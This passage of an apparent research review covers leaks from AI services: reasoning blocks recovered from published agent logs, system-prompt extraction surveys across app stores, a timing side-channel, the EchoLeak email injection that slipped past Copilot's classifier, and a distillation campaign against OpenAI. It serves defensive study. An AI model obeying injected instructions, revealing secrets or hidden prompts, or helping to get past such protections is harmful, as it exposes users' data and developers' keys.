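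A few traces recovered from published logs were in Chinese, Russian or Japanese, always the language of the conversation. Panfilov and colleagues could not tell whether the model had reasoned in that language or the recovery had changed the language. Only the providers could settle this, by decrypting the originals.

### What published logs contained

Developers publish the logs of agent sessions so that others can reproduce or continue the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face. The sessions contained 315,320 blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and the researchers recovered text from all of them.

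A judge model then listed the sensitive items in each trace, and a second pass removed placeholders, bare variable names and similar false alarms. At least one sensitive item appeared in 0.3% of blocks (1,028) and in 4.9% of sessions (328). The session figure is higher because a session counts if even one of its blocks leaks, and it is more relevant to someone about to publish a log.

In total, the researchers found 912 distinct items, including 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials. Much of the personal data was fictional, because some sessions came from benchmarks that give an agent an invented identity. Genuine user sessions accounted for 704 of the items, including these:

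| Kind of item | Number in genuine user sessions |
|---|---|
| Names | 130 |
| API keys, which give software access to a paid service | 62 |
| Postal addresses | 36 |
| Passwords | 33 |
| Personal email addresses | 30 |
| Access tokens | 24 |
| Private keys | 7 |
| Internet addresses of computers | 6 |

These counts probably overstate the number of usable credentials, because the instructions for the second pass were to treat doubtful values as real and to count well-formed keys even if they were described in the trace as revoked or intended only for testing. On the other hand, the researchers searched only some of the public logs. They expect private logs to contain more secrets but did not measure this. Their expectation is plausible because people tend to publish their less sensitive work.

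Of the 704 items, 64 (9%) did not appear in the visible conversation. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the model may have taken these items from its memory of earlier sessions, or that users may have deleted them from the visible text before publishing the logs. Recovery errors might also explain some cases, since a key with one wrong character would not match the visible copy.

The other 640 items also appeared in the visible conversation, so removing the blocks alone would not have protected them. But developers who redacted their logs could not see what remained inside the blocks, and redaction software missed it too because it searches only readable text. If the retailer published a log of the dishwasher conversation with the shopper's address replaced by a placeholder, the block could still contain the address. The retailer would have to delete the whole block, because any edit would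 invalidate it.

Asking an agent to remove sensitive values from a log can make the exposure worse. Panfilov and colleagues repeatedly found that, when asked to do this, the model went back through the conversation and listed the values in its hidden reasoning. The agent then removed them from the visible text, but the new reasoning block contained another copy of each one.

The scan also raised an ethical problem because it recovered other people's secrets. The researchers worked in an isolated environment, deleted the secrets after classifying and counting them, and gave their preliminary findings to the providers and dataset platforms before publication.

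### From the first report to the fixes

Matthew Green showed that blocks worked across sessions and accounts, and inferred that each provider was probably protecting all its customers' reasoning with one key. He reported his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing them on 29 May 2026. OpenAI called the report unreproducible, and his test scripts arrived too late to change the outcome. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications but might add a warning to its developer documentation. Panfilov and colleagues write that the providers in general saw no security implications, but Green attributes that view only to Anthropic.

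Green thought Anthropic's response was reasonable. When he moved blocks between sessions and tried to make models reveal the secrets in them, the models mostly kept the secrets he had told them to keep. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, though he could not say what harm would follow if they did not.

About five weeks later, in the first week of July, Panfilov and colleagues had a working attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the company saw the earliest activity in a campaign to extract its models' reasoning that same week. Panfilov and colleagues reported their methods to the three providers, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face, before publishing. All three providers acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working.

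The delay suggests that providers should not judge a flaw only by the harm that the first person to report it can demonstrate. Green had found the cause and proposed the right remedy in May but lacked a reliable way to exploit the flaw.

The failure of the old attacks is good evidence that the providers fixed the flaw the researchers used, but weaker evidence that no variant works. Some of these models are also available through cloud resellers such as Amazon Web Services, and a tester should check each reseller separately, because a fix to the provider's own interface may not cover them. Securing the blocks also doesn't protect everything a provider may want to protect. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) reported that competitors could gain much of the benefit by training on reasoning summaries.

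### Tying a block to its origin

The simplest remedy that Panfilov and colleagues propose is to put the customer's account identifier in the authenticated part of the block. When someone returns the block, the provider compares the identifier with the account making the request and rejects the request if they differ. This requires no extra storage and would stop strangers from reading blocks in published logs, but a competitor could still recover reasoning from blocks in its own account.

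Tying blocks to a conversation takes more work. The researchers suggest that each block should carry a fingerprint that depends on the block before it:

fingerprint in block n + 1 = H(user ∥ session ∥ H(rₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

Here rₙ is the reasoning in block n, ∥ joins pieces of text, and the salts are extra values mixed in to make the result harder to guess. H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. If someone moves a block into a different conversation, its fingerprint no longer matches what comes before it, and the provider can reject it.

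A fingerprint of the whole conversation so far would be stricter, but it would invalidate the blocks whenever a customer deleted old messages, branched off from an earlier point or switched to another model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend a weaker rule, under which the provider checks that the remaining blocks are in their original order.

Someone who sends back an entire conversation in order would still pass this check. This is a serious gap for published logs, which often contain the whole session, so the account check matters more for them.

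The researchers also propose several measures that don't depend on fingerprints:

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Store the reasoning on the provider's servers and give the developer a reference number | Anyone outside the provider holding the reasoning, even in encrypted form | More storage and complexity; hard to combine with zero data retention |
| Retire the old encryption keys | Recovery of reasoning from blocks that people have already published | Paused sessions lose their reasoning unless the provider reissues the blocks to verified owners |
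| Accept each block only once | Repeated use of a captured block | The provider has to keep a record of used blocks |
| Accept a block only with the model that produced it | Use of the block with any other model | Customers lose the earlier reasoning when they switch models |
| Train models to refuse to reproduce hidden reasoning | Some attempts that pass every other check | A model may still comply |
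| Delete the blocks before sharing a log | Any leak through the blocks | Nobody can resume the session with its reasoning intact; the visible text still needs redacting |

Deleting the blocks is the only one of these that developers can do themselves. It is also their most dependable option, because it works even if the provider's protection later fails.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted forms of binding. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI now ties reasoning to the messages before it. If someone edits an earlier message, the interface drops the reasoning that followed, and the application keeps running but the model continues without that reasoning. OpenAI also scans the inputs a model sends to tools for copied reasoning.

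Anthropic's restrictions vary by model, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made the original request can use reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some developers have had to update their software as a result.

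No form of encryption or binding can remove the risk entirely, because the model still has to read a returned block. Someone with a valid block may therefore get the model to repeat its contents. Panfilov and colleagues describe encrypted blocks as "semi-hidden" at best and warn users not to store secrets in them.

Matthew Green found another leak that binding would not stop. The length of a block, the number of reasoning tokens and the response time all show roughly how much a model has reasoned. In 80 trials, he used such signals to work out a planted secret of eight binary digits, although the visible answers revealed nothing. Response time is a particular concern because an ordinary chat user can measure it without seeing a block. Green suggests that models might have to decide whether a request is acceptable before reasoning about it, but notes that this decision often requires reasoning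 too.

### OpenAI's staged test

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, covers the company's measurements of resistance to reasoning extraction. OpenAI made these measurements in an internal red-teaming test, for which it chose the attackers and the targets. O'Shei gives the results for reasoning from earlier requests. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a short news item written by a language model, adds the results for reasoning from the current request and reports that there were six attacker models.

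| Reasoning that the attacker tried to extract | Success rate before | Success rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270 times |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 25 times |

Before the changes, reasoning from earlier requests was easier to extract than reasoning from the current one, but afterwards it was harder. The new binding may explain the reversal, since it can remove earlier reasoning from the context when someone tampers with the conversation. A model can't work without the reasoning for its current request, so training and filters have to protect that reasoning instead.

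The test does not show how much each measure contributed. The 54.0% is for GPT-6 Astra and the 0.2% is for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI changed the model as well as the safeguards around it. DoNews lists adversarial training (training on examples of attacks), filters on inputs and outputs, and the isolation of sessions from one another. To separate the effect of the new model from that of the new safeguards, OpenAI would have to test the old model with the new safeguards and the new model with the old ones. This would matter to customers who still use an older model, because they may benefit from new filters but not from new training.

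Even at these low rates, the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts. In 100 independent attempts, an attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate is 0.9%, and about an 18% chance if it is 0.2%. One success could be enough for someone looking for a password in a particular trace, but it is worth little to a competitor that needs many thousands of traces as training data.

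The 54.0% and 0.2% are averages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). If all six attackers made the same number of attempts, an average of 0.2% could mean that five never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time. A real adversary would use the method that works best.

### Anthropic's estimate from live traffic

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defences on the company's live service have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The two statements describe the same wide range. If distillers once took a billion tokens a week,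 they might now take anywhere from 10 million to 100 million.

To estimate this, Anthropic must first identify the distillers. They are paying customers, often with networks of fraudulent accounts, so their traffic looks much like that of other paying customers. Both the earlier and later figures omit any extraction the company never detects. If distillers have learned to avoid detection, the measured amount would fall even if they were extracting as much as before.

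The estimate could also fall because distillers went elsewhere. 许 reports that Anthropic itself warns that attackers can turn to less protected models if other companies do not build similar defences. Less reasoning would then leak from Claude, which is what Anthropic wants, but the drop would partly reflect how easy other models were to distil.

OpenAI's test avoids these problems because the company knows about every attempt and can check whether it succeeded, but its six attacker models may not resemble the people who attack the service. Staged tests also tend to leave out obstacles that real attackers face. Anthropic, for example, has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began, and it imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying. A method that succeeds in a staged test might therefore be too slow or expensive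 for a real campaign.

The two companies can't be ranked by these results, because the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is in the share of attempts that succeed, while the fall of 90 to 99 percent is in the quantity extracted. The quantity can drop because attackers make fewer attempts, even if the success rate stays the same.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic reports that its filter for extraction attempts wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. The AdvGuard detector has a false alarm rate of up to 3.4%, though the two filters look for different attacks in different traffic. On a service that handles a million ordinary requests, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 wrongly blocked. Customers may have to pay for those requests, because since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for requests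 that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false alarm rate is below 0.1%.

A filter with a low false alarm rate can still miss many extraction attempts. Anthropic could measure how many it misses by having a red team extract reasoning through ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who look for distillers. The share of the red team's traffic that the staff failed to spot would show how far to trust the estimate from live traffic.

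## Surveys of deployed applications

OpenAI and Anthropic measured leaks from their own services. Outside researchers have surveyed app-store applications that thousands of other developers built on language models. They report that most of these applications reveal their system prompts, although the researchers could seldom check the replies against the real prompts.

### Six platforms, 1,200 applications

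The broadest survey, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, appeared in June 2026. Yang, Zeng and colleagues selected 200 applications from each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They selected applications that varied in popularity, function and category. Applications on the GPT Store and Poe consist mainly of a system prompt, while the other four platforms also let developers add tools and workflows.

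The researchers collected extraction messages that security communities had already published, and sent each one to every application ten times. If a developer had given contact details, the researchers asked the developer whether the extracted text was the real system prompt. Otherwise, they looked for text with the same meaning in at least seven of the ten replies. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and a leak counted only if both agreed.

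This rule filters out instructions that a model makes up differently each time, but it can't show that a consistent answer is correct. A travel assistant might reply ten times that its job is to plan trips, which anyone could guess from its name. Confirmation from the developer is much stronger evidence, but the paper does not report how many leaks developers confirmed. The rule can also miss real leaks. An application that leaks on half of attempts has only a 17% chance of leaking at least seven times in ten, although the researchers gave each application several chances by using different messages.

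Yang and colleagues found leaks in 1,064 of the 1,200 applications, or 89%. The rate ranged from 81% on one platform to 93.5% on another, a gap too wide to attribute to chance with 200 applications on each. The overall figure weights all platforms equally, regardless of how many applications each hosts. The researchers anonymized the platforms in the results, so developers cannot use the findings to choose a safer one.

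About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had an instruction in the system prompt that was meant to prevent leaks. The researchers could not read the prompts that stayed hidden, so they could not compare leak rates with and without such an instruction. But even if all 136 applications that did not leak also had one, about 80% of the applications with an instruction still leaked.

### Strengthening the secrecy instruction

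To find out why secrecy instructions fail, Yang and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which a model gives different weights to earlier tokens as it generates the next one. During successful extractions, the three small open models they tested tended to put less weight on the secrecy instruction and more on the user's request, starting with the first token of the reply. The researchers call this attention drift.

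Their defence, AREA, adds a soft prompt directly after the secrecy instruction. A soft prompt is a set of trained numbers that takes the place of words in the model's input. Training adjusts only these numbers, not the model, so that the model gives more weight to the secrecy instruction, answers extraction attempts with a fixed refusal, and handles ordinary questions as before. Because the training rewards refusals directly, AREA's success does not prove that attention drift causes the leaks.

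The researchers compared defences on 50 system prompts, using 200 extraction messages per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A judge model scored leakage and usefulness from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction alone | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper, which checks answers for leaks | 5.85 | 5.57 |
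| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt with a soft prompt | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec, which replaces the prompt with numbers inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

The usefulness column reports a measure that most earlier experiments on hidden instructions left out. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, PromptKeeper almost eliminated complete copies of the instructions, but here it stopped few leaks on this model and made ordinary answers much worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of ordinary answers in realistic applications, which makes it harder for PromptKeeper to tell them from leaks.

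AREA requires access to the model's internals, so a platform that runs its own model could use it, but a retailer that rents one could not. Each system prompt also needs its own training run, which took about nine minutes on one high-end chip. In a stress test, the researchers repeatedly refined the attack messages and selected those whose replies came closest to the real prompt. After 90 rounds, the replies' average semantic similarity to the prompt was about 0.67, mostly because they paraphrased it. A real attacker could not select messages this way without already having the prompt.

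### A random sample from one store

An earlier survey covered only the GPT Store, where developers publish custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and tools. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of about 5% from a March 2024 list of 349,000 custom GPTs. They reported that 92.2% of the 14,904 they could still reach were vulnerable to extraction of the system prompt.

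The published leak counts cover only 4,648 custom GPTs. More than 10,000 of the sample were uncategorised or in a category called "Other", and the researchers counted only 200 from each group: the 100 most popular, the 50 least popular and 50 chosen at random. Of these 400, 93% leaked, the same share as in the other categories, so counting the rest would probably have changed little. The counts give an overall rate of 92.9%, which matches the body of the paper, but the abstract gives 92.2%.

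| | Ogundoyin and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Random, from a partial list of one store | 200 from each of six platforms, spread over popularity, function and category |
| Applications behind the leak rate | 4,648 | 1,200 |
| Attempts per application | One fixed message | Several public messages, ten times each |
| What counts as a leak | A reply that the researchers score as disclosing instructions | Text that the developer confirms, or that recurs in seven of ten replies and convinces two reviewers |
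| Leak rate | 92.9% | 81% to 93.5%, depending on the platform |

Ogundoyin and colleagues selected custom GPTs at random, which makes their sample better for estimating a rate across a store, but Yang and colleagues used a better test. Because Ogundoyin and colleagues used a single message, they would have missed applications that resist one wording but not another. They may also have counted invented instructions as leaks, since they describe no check of the extracted text against the real prompt or against repeated replies. They call their results a lower bound, which would be true only if they missed more leaks than they wrongly counted.

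The two surveys nevertheless agree closely, although they have different weaknesses. Ogundoyin and colleagues also cite earlier research that retrieved the system prompts of more than 7,000 custom GPTs and found nearly 90% vulnerable. Most public applications of this kind therefore probably leak, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

Evidence that customisation causes the problem is weaker. Ogundoyin and colleagues sent their extraction message to eight of OpenAI's own ChatGPT models, and none leaked. But those models had no outside developer's instructions to reveal, so the comparison does not show that customisation weakens a model's protection.

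### Many leaks, few recorded incidents

OWASP consulted the public record of security incidents for the first time when it compiled its 2026 list of risks. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) as detailed enough to sort.

The incidents counted for one quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters. OWASP's project leaders wanted the incident data to change a category's rank when it differed sharply from the vote, but they didn't want one unusual year to override the judgement of hundreds of people.

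The practitioner vote matched the incident data on sensitive information disclosure, but the two differed widely on prompt injection. Practitioners ranked it first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a defence effect, in which teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

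The surveys partly test this explanation. If defences were stopping most attacks, researchers should have trouble finding attacks that work, but Yang and colleagues extracted prompts from 89% of applications, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues extracted a planted secret from 86% of the models they could test. OWASP could fairly reply that it was describing mature security teams, whereas anyone can publish a custom GPT. A company may also do little to hide its system prompt but a lot to stop an injected instruction from issuing refunds. The surveys therefore contradict the explanation in the case of prompt extraction, but provide little evidence about more damaging kinds of injection.

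A simpler explanation for the low count is that most successful injections never enter a vulnerability database. These databases are best suited to specific faults in named products. OpenAI's bug bounty policy, which Yang and colleagues quote, says that model safety issues fit such programmes badly because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' report, but only Alibaba and Baidu gave the problem a severity rating. Sorting may lower the count further, because a classifier could reasonably file an injection that exposes customer records under sensitive information disclosure.

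The defence effect is also hard to reconcile with other parts of OWASP's account. Companies presumably work hard to protect sensitive data too, yet incidents involving it are common enough to match the vote. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that injection techniques are advancing faster than models' ability to detect them.

Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, suggests a more modest reading in the same article, that the vote measures what practitioners worry about while the incidents measure what has caused harm. If so, the low count needs no special explanation, but it does not prove that defences work either. OWASP would need to know how many injections organisations suffered but did not report to tell whether the count is low because defences work or because incidents are poorly recorded.

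### Whether a leaked prompt is a vulnerability

OWASP's 2026 list extends its earlier advice about system prompts to all hidden context. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover this context, and, as Invicti quotes the list, "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". If a developer follows this advice, a leaked prompt is not a security breach. SecureFlag agrees, and says the real risk comes from security mistakes that the prompt reveals, such as an embedded password, rather than from its wording.

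Yang and colleagues treat a system prompt leak as a vulnerability in itself, because they regard the prompt as valuable intellectual property and find that real prompts contain sensitive data. Ogundoyin and colleagues add that someone who copies a prompt can publish a clone of the application, possibly without its protections. OWASP's list partly supports this view. It describes how exposed context amplifies other risks by helping an attacker who knows the rules and tools to target later attempts, and it grades the severity from informational to critical.

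The dispute depends on what developers put in their prompts, which Yang and colleagues recorded. The application counts below are their percentages multiplied by the 1,064 applications that leaked.

| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logic: the task and the rules for doing it | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and inputs | 5.1% | 54 |
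| Material from a knowledge base, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal data, such as a phone number or home address | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as keys and private service addresses | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for defending the underlying model | 0.8% | 9 |

Leaked access secrets are the clearest case of harm. In one popular travel-planning application, the developer had put a key for the mapping service Amap in the system prompt so that the model could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service through the developer's account. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers, and other developers also revoked credentials, which suggests that at least some of the keys still worked. SecureFlag correctly identifies the developer's mistake, but the leak exposed the key to strangers. Both sides would recommend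 cancelling the key and keeping its replacement in ordinary code outside the context.

Private documents are harder to deal with, because an application may need them to answer questions. The retailer could follow OWASP's advice by moving its return decisions into code, but a product that answers questions about a private manual can't work without the manual. Its developer has to decide which users may see the manual.

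The five rarer kinds of content add up to about 15%, so roughly 85% of the leaked prompts contained only functional logic. For many of these, the first side is right that no security control failed. The loss is commercial and probably greatest on the GPT Store and Poe, where the system prompt is often most of the product. On the other platforms, someone who copies a prompt still lacks the tools and documents behind it.

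However, functional logic is a broad category that would cover both the retailer's harmless instruction to be polite and its 15% discount ceiling, so the 85% includes an unknown number of prompts whose exposure matters.

There is less evidence that leaked prompts help with later attacks. Tool names and a model's defensive rules could plausibly help. Most of the leaked defensive rules came from a single platform, where one set of rules may protect many applications. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how closely the leaked text resembled the prompt, not how useful it was to an attacker.

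Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers, and many of those who replied were surprised that users could extract a system prompt. Keeping secrets out of prompts is good practice, but that advice is little help to developers who thought the platform kept prompts private. A platform could protect prompts better or clearly warn developers that it can't keep them private.

Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem as medium severity for their platforms as a whole. That is a reasonable average, but individual leaks range from an instruction to be polite, which is less serious, to the Amap key, which is more serious. A tester who reports a leak in one application can rate its severity more accurately by considering the text that leaked.

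### What surveys can and cannot show

Laboratory tests use invented secrets, so they cannot show what developers actually put at risk. Only a survey could have found that about one in sixty leaking applications exposed an access secret. Similarly, the scan of published agent logs found real passwords that nobody had planted. Surveys also test the whole product, including any filters the platform has added, and they show how companies and developers respond to reports of problems.

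Researchers have less control in a survey than in a laboratory, where they know the system prompt and can recognise a partial or altered copy. In a survey they have to infer the prompt, and they learn nothing about the contents of prompts that do not leak. If careful developers both protect their prompts and keep keys out of them, the share of leaked prompts that contain keys will overstate how common embedded keys are across all applications.

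The choice of applications limits the results too. Both surveys covered products from public stores. About three quarters of the custom GPTs in the original sample by Ogundoyin and colleagues dated from the first two months after OpenAI introduced them in November 2023, when developers were publishing them in large numbers. A retailer's own assistant, with a paid team and a filter on its answers, may leak less often. Its leaks may also do more harm, since many of the surveyed applications had no customer records to expose.

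Surveys, like the scan of agent logs, extract text that belongs to other people. Yang and colleagues followed the platforms' usage limits, kept the extracted prompts on restricted servers and deleted them after informing the platforms and developers. They published no real prompt word for word. A legal expert supervised the work, and the project went through an internal ethics review because the university has no formal board for this kind of research. Withholding and deleting the prompts protects developers but prevents outsiders from checking whether the extracted texts were genuine.

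The applications also keep changing. When Ogundoyin and colleagues updated a list of custom GPTs that was less than a year old, they could no longer reach 1,813 of the 16,717 in their sample, about 11%. Recorded conversations rose from 2.5 million for the original sample to 18 million for the GPTs that remained. A platform can also replace the model behind all its applications at once. Several of the newest models withstood every attempt by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, so a platform that adopts one of them might leak far less than it did in the June 2026 survey, even if no developer rewrites a prompt.

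## Case reports of leaks

Case reports follow a single leak from discovery to repair, which surveys of how many applications leak under test rarely do. They also cover leaks that no survey of chatbots would test for. The four cases here have different causes, and only one is known to have involved an attacker.

### The campaign to extract OpenAI's reasoning

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a coordinated campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026), the activity began at a low volume on 1 July. It peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests matching the extraction pattern. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

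The 16,000 requests were attempts, and the figure does not show how many returned any reasoning or how much of the recovered text was accurate or useful for training a model.

The number of users is also uncertain. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that it had climbed to 15,000 by 28 July. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users when it investigated further. If the second account is right, the higher number partly reflects a wider search, not just a growing campaign. OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected.

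At the peak, users averaged only about four requests each over two days, so a detector that examines one account at a time would have had little data to analyze. AdvGuard's cluster analysis, for example, needs 30 similar messages in one session. A provider has to compare accounts to notice a campaign like this.

OpenAI reports that the operators got the models to reproduce protected reasoning in readable form. Nobody broke the company's encryption, entered its databases or directly reached users' stored conversations, it says. The loss was therefore mainly OpenAI's, although a flaw that the company has fixed had also exposed the blocks in customers' published logs.

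OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and added checks that hold back an answer if it seems to contain reasoning. It also shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because it believed other companies' models had the same weakness.

Testers could have found the weakness beforehand by checking whether the service accepts an encrypted block from anyone but its owner. Matthew Green had reported the weakness to OpenAI by the end of May. This test falls between the two kinds described earlier, since it checks an access rule but the leak appears in the model's output. It would not have revealed the campaign, which OpenAI found by monitoring its traffic.

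### Who was behind the campaign

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. OpenAI published no technical evidence for this attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

The claim grew as others repeated it. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its own models. But OpenAI's wording covers only part of the activity, and people associated with a company are not necessarily acting on its orders.

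Anthropic gave more explanation when it accused several Chinese companies of similar campaigns. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* cites matching internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic attributes one campaign, involving more than 150,000 exchanges, to DeepSeek. Outsiders still can't check the underlying records, but they can judge whether evidence of this kind would support the conclusion.

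The US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA published an advisory on such campaigns in September 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the advisory describes attempts to extract reasoning traces and to switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. China rejected the claims. The advisory makes it more plausible that a competitor would run a campaign like the one in July, but it does not establish who ran that one.

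### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a customer's emails, documents and other work files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that could lead Copilot to disclose a user's data after a single email from a stranger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that EchoLeak could expose any data in Copilot's context. The researchers called it a zero-click vulnerability because the victim did not have to click on anything.

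Microsoft completed its fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers did not need to act because Microsoft had fixed the flaw in the service itself.

EchoLeak is best described as a proven flaw with no known victims. Microsoft said that no attacker had obtained sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. This statement is some evidence, because the company runs the service and can search its records for signs of an attack. But outsiders cannot repeat that search, and a victim who never clicked on anything would have had no reason to complain.

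The underlying cause was that Copilot read a stranger's text and the user's private files in the same context and had a way to send data out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and writes that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. The attack that Aim Labs calls the first zero-click AI vulnerability was therefore new only in requiring no user action.

Ordinary permission checks would not have caught the flaw, because Copilot was allowed to read the files on the user's behalf. The researchers, quoted by TechRepublic, objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. By David C's rule of thumb, Copilot should have had no more access than the stranger while it processed the stranger's email.

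*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how an exploit got past several of Microsoft Copilot's protections in turn, including a classifier built to detect injected instructions. Each protection might have done well when tested alone, so testing had to cover the complete product.

Testers could have found the leak through the interface by planting markers in a test user's mailbox, allowing outside email, and monitoring everything that left the application. A tester who only typed questions into Copilot would have missed it, because the hostile text arrived by email. Microsoft's red team published its advice about private information and untrusted input in the same month Aim Labs reported the flaw. Still, it is much easier to know that a type of attack is possible than to find one that defeats every protection in a finished product.

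### An open database at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became widely known in January 2025 when it released its R1 reasoning model. On 29 January, Gal Nagli of the cloud security company Wiz reported that one of DeepSeek's databases was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, the earliest from 6 January. The logs included users' conversations in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An outsider could also have changed the data.

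Wiz told DeepSeek about the exposed database before publishing. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Reuters that DeepSeek secured it in less than an hour. He added that the fault was so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

The language model played no part in DeepSeek's leak, which exposed conversations through a database that had no password. Testing the chatbot's interface would not have revealed the fault, but a routine infrastructure scan for services without passwords would have found it quickly. The retailer's unprotected backup of chat transcripts was the same kind of fault.

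One more attempt to connect was enough to confirm the repair, but closing the database could not recover copies that other people might already have taken. A million log lines could come from far fewer than a million users, and Wiz's report doesn't show how many people's conversations the logs contained because Wiz limited its queries to avoid reading more private data than necessary.

### Shared conversations in search results

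In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a public link to a conversation could also tick a box to make it discoverable, which allowed search engines to list it. On 30 July, Fast Company reported that a Google search returned about 4,500 shared conversations. Some discussed mental health, addiction or abuse. The links did not show the user's account name, but users had often typed details that could identify them.

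OpenAI withdrew the option the next day and began working with search engines to remove the conversations from their results. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

This leak involved no attack, and the software worked as its designers intended. Users created a link and ticked the box, and the search engine listed a public page. The problem was that some users misunderstood what the box did. They may have wanted to send the conversation to a friend or keep the link for themselves.

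Three weeks later, Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had pressed a share button, and according to Forbes the product did not warn them that search engines could find the shared conversations. Because there was no box for users to misread, this leak is harder to attribute to a misunderstanding on their part.

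A usability test could have revealed the problem with ChatGPT's sharing feature, which neither infrastructure testing nor the usual interface testing would have flagged. The tester would ask ordinary people to share a conversation and then ask who could now read it. If several said "only the person I sent it to", OpenAI would have known about the problem before launch. Google's search engine had already listed shared conversations from Google's own chatbot, Bard, in 2023.

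Fast Company's search found about 4,500 leaked conversations, but 404 Media reported in August that a researcher had collected almost 100,000. Removing conversations from search results is only a partial remedy because it does not delete copies like the researcher's.

### The four cases compared

| | OpenAI campaign | EchoLeak | DeepSeek database | Shared ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
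| Information at risk | Hidden reasoning | Anything in Copilot's context | Conversations, secret keys, internal details | Conversations users had shared |
| Who found it | OpenAI | Aim Labs | Wiz | Journalists |
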